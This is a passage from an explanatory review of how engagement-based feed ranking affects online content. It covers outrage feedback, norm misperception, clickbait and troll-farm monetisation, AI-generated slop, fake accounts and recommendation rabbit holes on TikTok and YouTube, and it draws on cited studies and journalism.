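The experiments show that feedback and other people's example can each cause people to choose outrage, but they are a poor guide to how strong the effect is on real platforms. The instructions told participants to work out what their network liked, and the bonus gave them a reason to follow its tastes. Participants also chose between tweets written by strangers, whereas an author on Twitter who adopts an angrier tone has to defend it to friends and colleagues.

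A simulation by Konovalova and colleagues suggests that the audience makes a large difference. In their model, an author posts opinions at one of five positions, from strong support for one policy to strong support for its rival. After each post, the author revises the value of that position:

new value = (1 − b) × old value + b × feedback

The researchers set b to 0.5, so the latest feedback counted as much as all earlier feedback combined. Authors usually post at the positions with the highest values. Their contacts are more likely to react positively to opinions close to their own. At first, authors choose at random, so 40% of posts take one of the two extreme positions. By the twentieth post, this share falls to 29% if authors see only likes, and to 10% if they also see dislikes.

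In this model, likes make authors more moderate. The contacts hold opinions spread evenly across all five positions, and a post in the middle is fairly close to most of them. An author whose followers all belong to one political camp would get different feedback. The model also has no ranking, so every contact can react to every post. Its main lesson for platforms is that authors who never see a count of negative reactions have less reason to avoid extreme posts.

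### What people believe others think

*Algorithm-mediated social learning in online social networks* sets out the theory that people are inclined to learn from information that is moral, emotional, about their own group or from someone with prestige, and that algorithms show them more of it because it holds their attention. Under this theory, someone who judges what is normal from a feed may be misled if the feed is not typical of the network.

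People can overestimate others' outrage even without an algorithm. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, Luo and colleagues asked Twitter users how outraged they had been when they wrote particular tweets, then showed the tweets to other people. The readers thought the users had been more outraged than the users reported. Some overestimation would probably remain even in a perfectly representative feed.

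*Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four studies of the effects of ranking, with 7,295 people on a simulated platform. Ranking by engagement filled feeds with moral and emotional political posts that favoured the participant's own side. Participants then overestimated how common it was to post such things, and this overestimate was linked to a stronger intention to post them too.

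The evidence for the last step is weaker than for the others. The researchers varied the feed but not the belief, so the feed might have raised both the estimate and the intention in another way, such as by making people angry. Saying that one would post something on a simulated platform also has no real consequences. The studies included a bridging-based ranking, which favours posts that people from opposed groups both value. It reduced the moral and emotional posts, but participants then underestimated how common some kinds of these posts were.

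The Bluesky field experiment around the 2024 election found only part of this misperception. After the election, people with the engagement-based feed overestimated how much members of their network disliked the other political side, according to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026). This resembles the laboratory result. But they also underestimated how tolerant their network was of toxic posts, which the researchers had not expected. A quotation in Northwestern University's announcement appears to describe the opposite error, but Kellogg Insight's account matches *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*.

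William Brady suggests that toxic posts often come with angry objections, so readers conclude that people in the network disapprove of such posts. If that is right, showing people more toxic posts could make some of them less willing to imitate those posts, which would weaken the feedback loop.

The Bluesky study found no significant change in participants' own behaviour, but only 13.6% of them ever engaged with toxic content, and the most active 5% accounted for three quarters of that engagement. With so little activity to measure, the study could rule out large effects but would probably have missed a change of 2–3%. It also changed what participants read without changing how many likes their own posts received, so it could test whether people imitate what they see but not whether they respond to rewards.

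### When the most active readers set the ranking

People who post learn from those who react, who are not typical readers. In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects a list of news articles. They gave each reader and article a political position from −2 (strongly left) to 2 (strongly right), then sorted readers into left, centre and right groups. The chance that a reader clicked on an article depended on its place in the list and on how well its political position suited the reader.

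The researchers estimated these tendencies from a study of 432 Americans in May and June 2025. Each participant saw ten articles about the same event in random order, clicked on one and said whether they would like or share it. An article was 9% more likely to get a click than the one just below it, so the top article was about 2.2 times as likely to get a click as the tenth. People preferred articles that matched their views. After clicking, about half of those with strong views on either side said they would like or share the article, compared with 30–40% of everyone else.

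Each click adds points to an article's popularity, and the most popular articles go to the top. The number of points depends on two settings: the reward for active engagement, η (eta), and the degree of personalization, λ (lambda), which runs from 0 to 1.

| Whose ranking receives the points | Click only | Click with a like or share |
|---|---|---|
| The reader's own group | 1 | 1 + η |
| Each of the other groups | 1 − λ | (1 − λ)(1 + η) |

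When η and λ are both zero, every click adds one point to a single ranking that all readers share. When η is 100 and λ is 1, a right-leaning reader who shares an article adds 101 points to it in the right-leaning group's ranking and none in other groups' rankings.

In a second experiment, 1,534 people used lists that changed with each click under one of these two pairs of settings. Under the personalized, engagement-based ranking, left- and right-leaning readers clicked about 20% more often on the most extreme articles from their own side and 15–20% less often on centrist ones. A strongly right-wing article rose from an average position of 7.7 in the shared list to 3.2 in the right-leaning group's list. Centrist readers' clicks hardly changed.

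Results for individual topics are less certain because the researchers ran only three separate lists for each topic and ranking. Readers chose more extreme articles on all four topics, but for climate change the difference was too small to rule out chance. The gap between left- and right-leaning readers' choices widened on vaccination, immigration and climate change, but not on gender policies.

The experiment changed personalization and the engagement reward together, so it can't show how much each contributed. In simulations that varied them separately, both pushed readers towards more extreme articles, and personalization had the stronger effect. The simulations' predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with the experiment's results, which is some reason to trust them here. *Ranking for engagement*, an earlier theoretical paper by Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, also predicted that giving likes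 and shares more weight would increase misinformation along with engagement.

Parts of the study's design exaggerate what a platform does. A like or share counted as much as about a hundred clicks, everyone had to click on something, and all four topics were controversial. The design may also understate the effect, since readers could not write comments or return to an article to argue. Large platforms also predict each user's reactions individually, while the study added up points for three political groups.

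Nobody in the experiment wrote an article, so it doesn't measure how rewards for engagement change what authors write. It does suggest why authors might misjudge what their readers want. The order of the right-leaning group's list would mostly depend on the minority of readers who liked or shared what they read. A publisher looking at it would see strongly partisan articles near the top and might wrongly conclude that the audience wanted more of them.

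### The argument that ranking selects the supply of misinformation

Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, applies this reasoning to false and misleading posts. Ranking rewards some messages, people who post learn what spreads, and over time the information available to everyone changes. Clementson calls ranking a "selection environment", like a habitat in which some animals leave more offspring than others. Platforms could therefore damage public information even if using a different feed for a few months changed no reader's mind.

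Clementson's article is a commentary that starts from experiments on readers. Experiments on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 found no measurable change in several political attitudes, while a later one on X found that the ranked feed shifted some opinions. Clementson is right that neither result settles what happens to the supply of posts, because the experiments studied readers. The claim that the supply has become worse is a hypothesis that needs separate evidence.

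There is some evidence for each step separately. Ranking gives certain posts more reach, and the Twitter data and laboratory experiments suggest that users respond to rewards when they post. But those studies measured outrage, and an outraged post may be accurate. Users saw less misinformation when Facebook stopped counting angry reactions in its ranking in 2020, but the same false posts may just have ranked lower. The leaked documents don't show whether anyone wrote fewer of them.

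The political scientist Kevin Munger goes further than Clementson and suggests that the influence of audience feedback on people who post is "by far the largest effect" of social media. That estimate comes from Munger's own model of supply and demand. It is a reasonable guess because professional creators watch their numbers closely, but nobody has measured the effects of feedback on authors and of exposure on readers in a way that allows a direct comparison.

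### Calm users who leave

Posts on a platform can also become angrier on average because calm users leave, without anyone learning to write angrier posts. On a hypothetical platform where 20 angry users each post five times a day and 80 calm users each post once, the angry users write 100 of the 180 daily posts, or 56%. If half of the calm users leave and everyone else posts as before, the angry users' share rises to 71%.

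*Rising Moralization in Social Media Discourse* analysed 9.7 million posts and found that moral language on Twitter rose sharply between 2013 and 2021. Individual users moralized more over time. Those who already moralized a lot also became more active, while those who did so less drifted away. Moral language also rose on Reddit, and on both platforms it rose faster than in two collections of traditional media, which makes it less likely that social media simply followed a change in public debate.

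Using national surveys, Törnberg (2025), in *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024*, found that Americans used social media less in 2024 than in 2020, and that the youngest and oldest were increasingly staying off it altogether. Across platforms, the people who posted most about politics were the most partisan. Törnberg concludes that the online public is becoming smaller and more extreme as casual users lose interest.

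Ranking could be one of the many reasons people give up social media, though neither study isolates its effect. In LinkedIn's experiment, people were more likely to stay active when their posts got more attention, so a formula that gives calm posts little reach may discourage the people who write them. Brady told Kellogg Insight that many users also keep their opinions to themselves because they expect to be attacked. If they stay silent because the ranked feed looks more hostile than the network is, their silence makes the network itself more hostile, and even a newest-first feed would show that.

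## Spam, fake accounts and mass-produced posts

Some people post only to make money from engagement. They may live thousands of miles from their audience, copy most of what they publish and run many accounts. If feeds showed only posts from followed accounts, newest first, these people would need followers before anyone saw their posts. Ranked feeds also include posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so a new page can reach a large audience almost immediately.

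### How false popularity helps a post

The software has little evidence about a new post, so early reactions are important. Filippo Menczer, a computer scientist, and his colleagues studied an algorithm that ranked items by both quality and popularity. Menczer (2021) reports in *Facebook's algorithms fueled massive foreign propaganda campaigns during the 2020 election* that relying on popularity was more likely to lower the overall quality than to raise it. When few people have seen an item, its likes depend largely on luck. The algorithm can then promote a poor item that got lucky until it is popular enough to keep rising.

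Spammers can seek more engagement by copying a post that has already done well, asking readers for likes, or getting likes and comments from fake accounts that they own or hire. Systems like X's score a post by how likely each viewer is to react, so a bought like doesn't directly add to the score. It can still help by giving the software false data about who enjoys the post, and by impressing people who see the count. Menczer's group tested how the count affects people, using a game that imitates a news feed. Players were more likely to like or share articles from unreliable sources when they could see that many others had done so.

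There is little public evidence on how far bought engagement moves posts up a real feed, though copying is much better documented. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026), a study of how people think about low-quality AI content, points out that platforms assume likes are genuine when they treat them as a sign of interest, and cites concerns about coordinated bots.

### From a new page to a payment

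After Myanmar's military coup in 2021, people in Cambodia and Vietnam made money from Facebook posts about the crisis. Hao (2021), in *How Facebook and Google fund global misinformation*, an investigation for MIT Technology Review, drew on material that the digital rights researcher Victoire Rio had found in the operators' private groups. The business worked roughly like this:

1. The operator sets up several pages, sometimes with fake accounts to manage them.
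2. The operator finds posts and videos that are already popular in the target country and copies them. Automated tools do much of the work, so the operator needn't know the language.
3. The same article goes up on several pages. This could as much as double the number of people who clicked on it.
4. Facebook's ranking shows some of these posts to people who follow none of the pages.
5. Readers open the article and see ads. Under Instant Articles, a program that displayed articles inside the Facebook app, Facebook could supply the ads, keep 30% of the revenue and pay the publisher the rest.
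6. If Facebook expels a page from the program, the operator appeals or starts another page. Rio said that a separate team handled appeals with only basic checks, and that some operators were back within hours.

In Myanmar, a successful clickbait operator could earn thousands of dollars a month, or ten times the average salary. In 2015, legitimate media ran six of the ten websites with the most Facebook engagement there. Facebook opened Instant Articles to publishers worldwide in 2016. A year later, only two of the top ten were legitimate, and by 2018 none were. Most of that fall came before Facebook adopted its 2018 ranking formula, MSI, so MSI can't be the main explanation. The timing fits the idea that Instant Articles payments attracted clickbait publishers, but rising ethnic tension in those years also created demand for alarming stories.

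Hao's team found more than 2,000 pages in Cambodia and Vietnam that behaved in this way. Joe Osborne, a spokesman for Facebook's parent company Meta, called the analysis flawed, saying that many of the pages had never earned money from Facebook. But he also said that about half of the Cambodian pages had registered for a payment program at some point, more than the 35% the reporters had counted.

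People who post for money have no reason to care about the topic, so they post whatever ranks well. Twinmark Media, a company in the Philippines, switched from celebrity news to promoting Rodrigo Duterte during his 2016 presidential campaign. Former employees said they had found that posts in favor of Duterte did best, though many people assumed that politicians had hired the company. Facebook and Google reportedly paid Twinmark as much as $8 million before Facebook removed its pages in 2019. Neither company confirmed the amount.

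Facebook objects when people confuse such spammers with political influence campaigns. Hao's experts replied that the two often look the same to readers, and that spammers can sell their audiences to political operators. But the distinction matters for choosing a response, because cutting off payments should discourage someone who posts for money but won't stop a government that wants to influence an election.

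The pattern continued after Instant Articles ended. *Truth, a casualty in Meta's content monetization program* (Docot, 2026) describes PH News Now, a Philippine Facebook page created on 21 April 2026. Between 2 and 5 May, the page posted six clips, each twice, in which an AI-generated newsreader promised schoolchildren a nonexistent grant of up to 10,000 pesos for supplies. The clips drew more than 1.5 million views and almost 11,000 shares. The page was less than two weeks old when it posted the first clip, so unless it bought advertising, most of those views must have come from recommendations and shares. Docot sees revenue as the motive. The clips also sent parents to a registration form, so the operator may have wanted their personal details too.

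### Facebook's 2019 study of troll farms

The best evidence on how such pages find their audience is an internal Facebook report from 2019 by Jeff Allen, then a data scientist at the company and later head of the Integrity Institute. Its main title was "How Communities are Exploited on Our Platforms", according to the University of Sydney's *Facebook a troll's paradise*. Allen studied pages that people in Eastern Europe, mainly Kosovo and Macedonia, ran for American readers. He called the operators troll farms, meaning groups that publish provocative material in bulk while hiding who they are.

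Facebook pages run by troll farms together reached 140 million Americans a month, according to Salon's *Facebook allowed trolls to reach 140 million Americans a month* (2021). Troll farms ran all of the top 15 pages for Christian Americans, 10 of the top 15 for Black Americans and 4 of the top 12 for Native Americans. The most popular page for Black Americans reached 30 million people a month. Hao's article gives the farms' total reach as "nearly half a million Americans", which is probably a mistake for nearly half of all Americans.

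Allen found that 75% of the people who saw the farms' posts had never followed any of the pages. If that share applies to the whole audience, about 105 million people each month saw posts from pages they had never followed.

Hao and Menczer both attribute this to Facebook's recommendations. That is broadly right, but ranking by engagement may not account for all 105 million. In Facebook's 2018 test, users without ranking saw even more from pages they didn't follow. The farms benefited from two separate decisions. Facebook let posts from unfollowed pages into the feed, and it then favored the ones most likely to get a reaction. To find out how much the second decision added, Facebook would have had to compare the farms' reach under different ranking formulas.

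Monthly reach also counts someone who scrolled past one post the same as someone who read fifty. University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) describes a later study of 231 million adult American Facebook accounts. For the median user, only 1.1% of the content seen came from sources that fact-checkers had repeatedly caught posting falsehoods. This is consistent with Allen's figures, since a very large number of people can each see a little. The 1.1% also excludes spam that isn't misinformation, such as a page full of stolen jokes.

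At one point, as many as 60% of the web domains in Instant Articles used the farms' spammy writing tactics. In the first half of 2019, before Allen finished his report, Facebook started checking whether publishers' material was original and stopped paying those who mostly copied. The checks concentrated on videos and could miss a plagiarized article. Facebook later penalized pages falsely presented as local to another country, and pages that built an audience on one subject before switching to another.

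Allen thought this left the main weakness in place. He wrote that Facebook had "not fundamentally changed" the platform to resist such operators, and five of the farms in his report were still active two years later. He proposed ranking pages partly by authority, which software can estimate from a page's position in the network of links between pages and sites. A page could then no longer reach the top with copied posts alone. Facebook said publicly that it had already been investigating the subject when Allen wrote his report.

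### AI-generated images and videos

Image generators let spammers make pictures instead of copying other people's work. They also weaken originality checks, because every generated picture is technically new. *How Spammers and Scammers Leverage AI-Generated Images on Facebook for Audience Growth* (2024) examined pages that posted such pictures without saying how they were made. At least 43 of the pages posted invented houses or cabins, 25 posted children, 17 posted wood carvings and 10 posted Jesus. The most successful picture among the study's examples drew 1.4 million reactions, comments and shares. Facebook sometimes recommended the images to people who didn't follow the pages. The researchers suspected that this explained part of the engagement, but they couldn't measure how much from outside the company.

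*Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From* (Koebler, 2024) traced many of these AI-generated pictures to creators in India, Vietnam and the Philippines. Facebook was paying them for popular posts, and they had learned how to make money this way from YouTube influencers and guides sold on Telegram.

"AI slop" has become the usual name for low-quality, mass-produced AI material. Its economics depend on volume. Suppose one post in a thousand goes viral. Someone who makes two posts a day by hand will wait about 500 days on average for a viral post, while someone who generates 200 a day will wait about five. The failed posts do the poster almost no harm, because ranking hides them from nearly everyone.

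Several groups have since tried to measure how common AI material is. Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, examined the top 30 search results for 13 hashtags in Spain, Germany and Poland. They chose search results because a feed depends heavily on what its user has watched before. Kapwing, a company that sells AI video tools, instead recorded the first 500 videos that a platform showed to a new account. The Decoder reported Kapwing's result for YouTube in *One in five YouTube Shorts shown to new users is AI-generated slop*, and Southern (2026) reported its result for TikTok in *TikTok Shows 3x More AI Slop Than YouTube, Report Finds*. Cui (2026), in *Scrolling through ghosts*, gave figures from GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI material.

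| Sample | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Top TikTok search results, June 2025 | Any AI-generated imagery | About 25% |
| First 500 YouTube Shorts on a new account, 2025 | AI-generated videos | 21% |
| First 500 TikTok videos on a new account, 2026 | AI slop | 59% |
| 43 million posts on several platforms, from mid-July 2026 | Posts that GPTZero's tool flagged as AI | Over 18% |
| LinkedIn posts in the same collection | Posts that GPTZero's tool flagged as AI | 42% |

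On Instagram, Stanusch and colleagues found only 13 posts with AI imagery among the top results. Comparable measurements of Facebook's feed are hard to find, although much of the early reporting on slop was about Facebook.

The TikTok figure of 59% needs the most caution because it comes from about 295 videos on one account. Constantin (2026), in *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop*, links it to a study of 10,742 videos, but those were a separate sample from 20 popular categories, according to PCWPlus' *A TikTok nagyrészt AI szemetet lapátol az új felhasználók elé*. The figure indicates what TikTok may show someone it knows nothing about, and a user who skips AI slop would probably soon see less of it.

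None of these figures measures amplification, because a new account follows nobody and so has no newest-first feed to compare against. The most useful baseline would be the AI share of all uploads. If 59% of new TikTok videos were slop, the ranking would be leaving that share unchanged, but if only 20% were, it would be roughly tripling it.

The definitions also differ. According to The Decoder, Kapwing counts material as slop only if it is careless, low in quality and meant to farm views or influence opinions. That leaves a good deal to the judgment of whoever sorts the videos. GPTZero's figure includes sincere posts that people wrote with a chatbot's help. Its sample is whatever the tool happened to scan, which may not be typical.

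The evidence is clearer that many of these posts come from specialists. Accounts that use automated tools to publish mainly AI material supplied over 80% of the AI imagery in the TikTok search results. Search Engine Journal's *YouTube's AI slop problem and how marketers can compete* reports that Kapwing looked at 15,000 trending YouTube channels and found 278 that published only slop. Those 278 channels had 63 billion views and, by Kapwing's estimate, earned $117 million a year from ads. One Indian channel about an animated monkey accounted for an estimated $4.25 million of that.

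### Paying for engagement

Most large platforms now pay some creators directly, so a spammer can make money from posts that get attention without running a website with ads. 404 Media's *America's polarization has become the world's side hustle* describes these payments as almost the only funding for the international trade in posts about American politics. On Facebook, creators can see roughly what they earn per thousand "qualified" views, but Meta doesn't publish how it calculates payments, according to Stuff's *Why Meta is paying for controversial content* (2026).

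As Stuff points out, Meta decides separately whether to allow a post, how widely to recommend it and whether to pay for it. The company could stop paying for hoaxes without removing them. In practice, its payment rules are loose. What To Fix's *Demonetizing Repeat Disinformers* (2026) examined 290 Facebook pages that fact-checkers had corrected at least ten times each between 2020 and 2025. Meta had invited accounts with as many as 464 fact-checks to join its payment program, and some accounts collected up to 30 "false" ratings before Meta paused their payments, according to the Social Science Research Council's *(De)monetizing Repeat Disinformers*. Euronews' *Banned but still paid* (2026) reported that some pages kept earning after Meta suspended them.

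The rules seem to have some effect. In Europe, about 22% of eligible low-credibility accounts on Facebook appear to earn ad money, compared with 51% of high-credibility ones, according to Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe*. On YouTube the shares are 81% and 90%, so a poor record for accuracy makes little difference there.

No public experiment has measured how much payments increase spam. LinkedIn's 42% figure suggests that people also publish many AI posts for other reasons, since most of its users post to help their careers rather than to earn a share of ad revenue. Payment probably matters most where it is large compared with local wages, as it was in Myanmar.

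### Accounts that misstate their country

In November 2025, X began to show where each account is based. Several prominent accounts that presented themselves as American supporters of Donald Trump appeared to be based abroad. Axios' *X's new location feature exposes political accounts based outside the U.S* (2025) suggested X's revenue sharing as a possible motive. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, identified popular accounts of this kind in Eastern Europe, Asia and Africa. According to Fortune (2025), these accounts had helped spread a false story that Democrats bribed the moderators of a 2024 presidential debate.

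The locations are not fully reliable. The Week's *X's location update exposes international troll industry* noted that some users complained theirs were badly wrong, and Social Media Today reported that X acknowledged the information might not yet be completely correct. A foreign location also doesn't prove deceit, since an American may live abroad. The evidence is stronger for accounts that explicitly claimed to be in the United States.

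DiResta's *On the Internet No One Knows You're a "MAGA patriot" in Lagos* attributes these accounts to the incentives X created. X shares ad revenue with accounts that get high engagement, and it sells blue check marks without seriously verifying buyers' identities. Twitter's 2023 code raised the ranking scores of paying subscribers' posts, so an impostor could buy both an appearance of authenticity and a better position in the feed.

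A journalist writing for Indicator, a newsletter about digital investigations, found 95 Facebook pages with 7.7 million followers that regularly posted invented headlines. Meta removed 81 of them because fake accounts managed them or they posed as American while posting about politics and social issues. As a rough estimate, stricter identity checks at the start might therefore have stopped about 85% of these pages. The other 14 stayed up, although they posted the same kind of hoax.

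Identity checks would do much less about slop. The monkey channel's owner doesn't pretend to be anyone else and could pass any identity check. The channel depends on recommendations and ad payments. The troll farms needed both lax identity checks, which let people in Kosovo pose as Black Americans, and recommendations, which showed their posts to people who had never followed them. If the pages had been honestly labeled, some readers might have trusted them less, but their copied posts could still have scored well.

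### Counting and removing fake accounts

Platforms usually publish how many accounts they remove, but that number is a poor guide to how many fake accounts remain. Facebook disabled about 2.1 billion fake accounts between January and September 2018, over 99% of them before anyone reported them. A spammer who registers a thousand accounts adds a thousand to that total if Facebook disables them all, even if none lasts long enough to post. The 99% is a share of the accounts Facebook caught, so it doesn't show how many it missed.

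Recent figures are narrower. Meta (2026) announced in December that it had removed over 1.8 million accounts suspected of sextortion in three months. Sextortion is blackmail over intimate images and has little to do with ranking. According to the Indian newspaper Punjabi Jagran (2026), Meta also says that AI moderation has cut complaints about fake celebrity accounts by up to 80% and its own mistaken decisions by more than 60%. Complaints are closer to what users experience than removals are, but "up to" describes the best result rather than the typical one. A current, independently checked figure for the share of active accounts that are fake is missing.

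Stricter enforcement also hurts honest users. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that Meta's software was deleting Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake, and that people who appealed often had to deal with more AI.

Other measures leave the account alone but reduce what it gains. X announced that its payments would give more weight to engagement from a creator's home region, to discourage what Bier called "gaming the attention of US or Japanese accounts", according to Engadget's *X is changing its revenue-sharing policy*. Posing as an American would become less profitable, but the posts could still rank as high as before. YouTube tightened its rules on mass-produced videos in July 2025, and in January 2026 its chief executive, Neal Mohan, promised further action against slop. Kapwing still found many slop channels in October 2025, three months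 after the new rules, but without an earlier count it is impossible to tell whether the rules had reduced their number.

On 2 December 2026 Meta introduced a ranking penalty for realistic AI material that lacks a label. Facebook and Instagram will limit the reach of such material and stop recommending accounts that repeatedly break the rule, according to Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*. Creators can recover their reach by adding the label. The policy targets deception, so labeled slop and obvious cartoons can spread as before. It also depends on Meta recognizing unlabeled material. In June 2025, only 3 of the 13 Instagram posts with AI imagery that Stanusch and colleagues found were labeled, compared with about half on TikTok.

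## Watch time and the recommendation of harmful and sexual videos

People decide to like or reply to a post, but they can watch a video without deciding to on an app like TikTok, where each video fills the screen and starts by itself. The app can measure watch time for every video that appears, including the ones users leave after a second. It records the same watch time for someone who stares at a car crash for twenty seconds as for someone who enjoys twenty seconds of a cookery lesson.

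In a 2026 Harvard and Michigan State University guide for judges, Costello, Kavanaugh and colleagues explain that platforms treat pauses, rewatches and scrolling speed as signs of preference, even when they are accidental. They compare the feed to a grocery store that rearranges itself for each customer. If someone lingers near the candy, the candy aisle grows, even if that person was trying to avoid candy. An endowment of the American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' association, paid for the guide, but the guide's account of the mechanism matches engineers' descriptions.

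Ruofan Ding worked on TikTok's recommendation software from 2020 to 2024. He told the BBC that engineers paid little attention to what posts contained, according to a 2026 report that the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline republished. "To us, all the content is just an ID, a different number," he said. His team relied on separate safety teams to remove harmful posts. If the safety teams miss a video about self-harm, the software ranks it like any other video that people keep watching.

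In early 2025, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues ran pairs of TikTok bots that scrolled through 250 videos in each of four sessions (*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, 2025). Watching changed the recommendations more than liking or following did, and its effect grew when a bot watched for longer or replayed a video. Earlier audits had found that following mattered most. The ranking of the three is uncertain because TikTok's records suggested that it had ignored some of the bots' likes and follows.

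A feed can narrow even if the user never likes a video. Suppose 5% of the videos are sad, and a user watches sad videos for twice as long as others. If the software filled each new batch in proportion to the time the user spent on each kind of video in the previous batch, the sad share would rise to about 10%, 17%, 30%, 46% and then 63%. With batches of 20 videos, the feed would be mostly sad after 100 videos. Real systems add variety on purpose. *AutoLike* (2025) cites a study of real TikTok use in which only 30% to 50% of videos were personalized.

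The Wall Street Journal tested TikTok in 2021 with more than 100 automated accounts and found that watch time was central to its recommendations, according to *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025). One account lingered on sad videos. After it had watched 224 videos, which took about 36 minutes, 93% of the videos that followed were about sadness or depression. TikTok replied that real people have more varied interests than a bot. The median user watches about 90 videos a day, so a person who lingered only on sad videos would typically need two or three days to reach the same point, though a heavy user could reach it in one sitting.

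### YouTube and the rabbit hole

Long before TikTok became popular, critics feared that YouTube was similarly leading viewers to more extreme political videos. *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation* summarizes examples from the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci. People who watched Donald Trump's campaign videos in 2016 were recommended videos of white supremacists and Holocaust deniers, and videos of Bernie Sanders led to left-wing conspiracy theories about the September 11 attacks. Tufekci suggested that YouTube might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". According to this idea, which became known as the rabbit hole, extreme videos hold attention, so software designed to increase viewing time recommends something a little more extreme each time.

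In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules or could misinform people in harmful ways, such as those promoting a fake cure for a serious illness. The videos stayed on the site, and a channel's subscribers could still get recommendations for them. YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* reports that the company had made more than 30 changes by December.

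YouTube reported that the time Americans spent watching recommended videos of this kind from channels they did not subscribe to had fallen by 70%. That figure excludes viewing by subscribers and viewing that began with a search or a link from another site. Total viewing could therefore have fallen by much less. Most outside research began after these changes, so it can't show whether Tufekci was right about the earlier system.

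Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, looked for signs of radicalization in 72 million comments. Besides mainstream media channels, they studied three groups:

- the "Intellectual Dark Web", academics and podcasters who discuss controversial subjects such as race and IQ
- the "alt-lite", which flirts with white supremacist ideas but disowns them
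- the alt-right, which openly supports ideas such as a white ethnostate

The researchers looked at people who had commented only on the two milder groups' videos in 2017. Of those they could still follow in 2018, about 12% had gone on to comment on alt-right videos, compared with under 5% of people who had commented only on media channels. About 40% of alt-right commenters in 2018 had previously commented only on the two milder groups' videos.

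This is good evidence that people moved towards the alt-right, but comments can't show what moved them. To test the recommendations, the researchers simulated viewers who followed five random recommendations in a row. About 4% of those who started from an alt-lite channel reached an alt-right channel through YouTube's suggested channels, but only about 0.05% did through suggested videos. The researchers warned against bold conclusions because they had collected the suggestions without logging in, so YouTube couldn't adapt them to a viewing history. The suggestions also dated from between May and July 2019, after YouTube's first changes.

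Mark Ledwich and Anna Zaitsev studied recommendations on about 800 political channels and concluded that YouTube favoured mainstream and neutral ones, according to *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024). They too used logged-out accounts, so their result doesn't establish what YouTube recommended to people who already watched extreme videos.

### What real viewers did

In *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2020) studied real viewers instead of simulated ones. They analysed the desktop browsing of 309,813 Americans from 2016 to 2019, mostly before YouTube's changes. For each political video a person watched, they checked which page that person had visited just before.

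| Page visited just before | Far-right videos | Centrist videos | Left-leaning videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another YouTube video | 36% | 32% | 40% |
| A site outside YouTube | 41% | 40% | 34% |
| YouTube's homepage | 8% | 9% | 11% |
| Search | 6% | 14% | 10% |
| A channel or user page | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| Other | 2% | 3% | 2% |

YouTube's recommendations beside videos and on the homepage led to about 44% of far-right views and 51% of left-leaning ones, so far-right videos did not depend unusually heavily on recommendations. In sessions of at least 20 videos, far-right videos were no more common near the end than at the beginning. People who watched them also visited far-right websites more than other YouTube users did.

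The data didn't include recommendations that people ignored, or any viewing on phones. Viewers with several browser tabs open may also have reached more videos through recommendations than the table shows. Even so, if YouTube had been leading many people step by step towards the far right before 2019, far-right viewing should have increased somewhat within long sessions.

In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) used a browser extension to record both what 1,181 Americans watched on YouTube and what the site recommended to them between July and December 2020. They distinguished "extremist" channels, such as those of white supremacists, from "alternative" channels, which present discredited views as unfairly silenced. The "alternative" category is broad and includes Joe Rogan's podcast.

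Only 6% of participants watched anything from an extremist channel, and 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on these channels. A person counted as falling into a rabbit hole if they followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel that was more extreme than the one they were watching, and did not subscribe to that channel or any like it. This happened to 3% of participants, and for 1% of participants the new channel was extremist.

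One percent of YouTube's 250 million American users would still be 2.5 million people, although a figure based on so few participants is imprecise. For people who were already watching extremist channels, 41% of the suggestions beside a video led to more of them.

Chen and colleagues found that people who subscribed to at least one channel of the same type supplied 93% of the views of alternative channels and 85% of the views of extremist ones. People who had expressed more hostility towards women or Black Americans in an earlier survey also tended to spend more time on these channels. These findings suggest that viewers mostly chose the videos. But recommendations may have introduced some viewers to a channel, as *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* points out. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that the people most open to these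 videos may have been radicalized before 2019.

### Why the bots found more than the browsing records did

*Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) reported a more worrying result from 100,000 test accounts. Each account watched 100 videos of one political leaning for 30 seconds each, then repeatedly followed YouTube's "up next" suggestions.

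On a scale from −1 (very left) to 1 (very right), suggestions for the most right-wing accounts moved only from 0.77 to 0.79, and those for the most left-wing from −0.75 to −0.79. The share of suggestions from "problematic" channels rose more, from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, and 36% of accounts encountered at least one such channel. The researchers' list of 4,150 problematic channels included white nationalists and QAnon, a conspiracy movement, but also socialists and religious conservatives, so some encounters were less alarming than others.

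Much of the gap between the 36% and Chen and colleagues' 3% comes from how long the bots kept going. If 2% of suggestions lead to problematic channels, someone who follows one suggestion has a 2% chance of reaching such a channel, and someone who follows 20 has a chance of 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. Real people seldom watch that way. In the browsing records from 2016 to 2019, 80% of YouTube sessions contained a single video. The definitions also differ, because Chen and colleagues counted only moves to a more extreme kind of channel.

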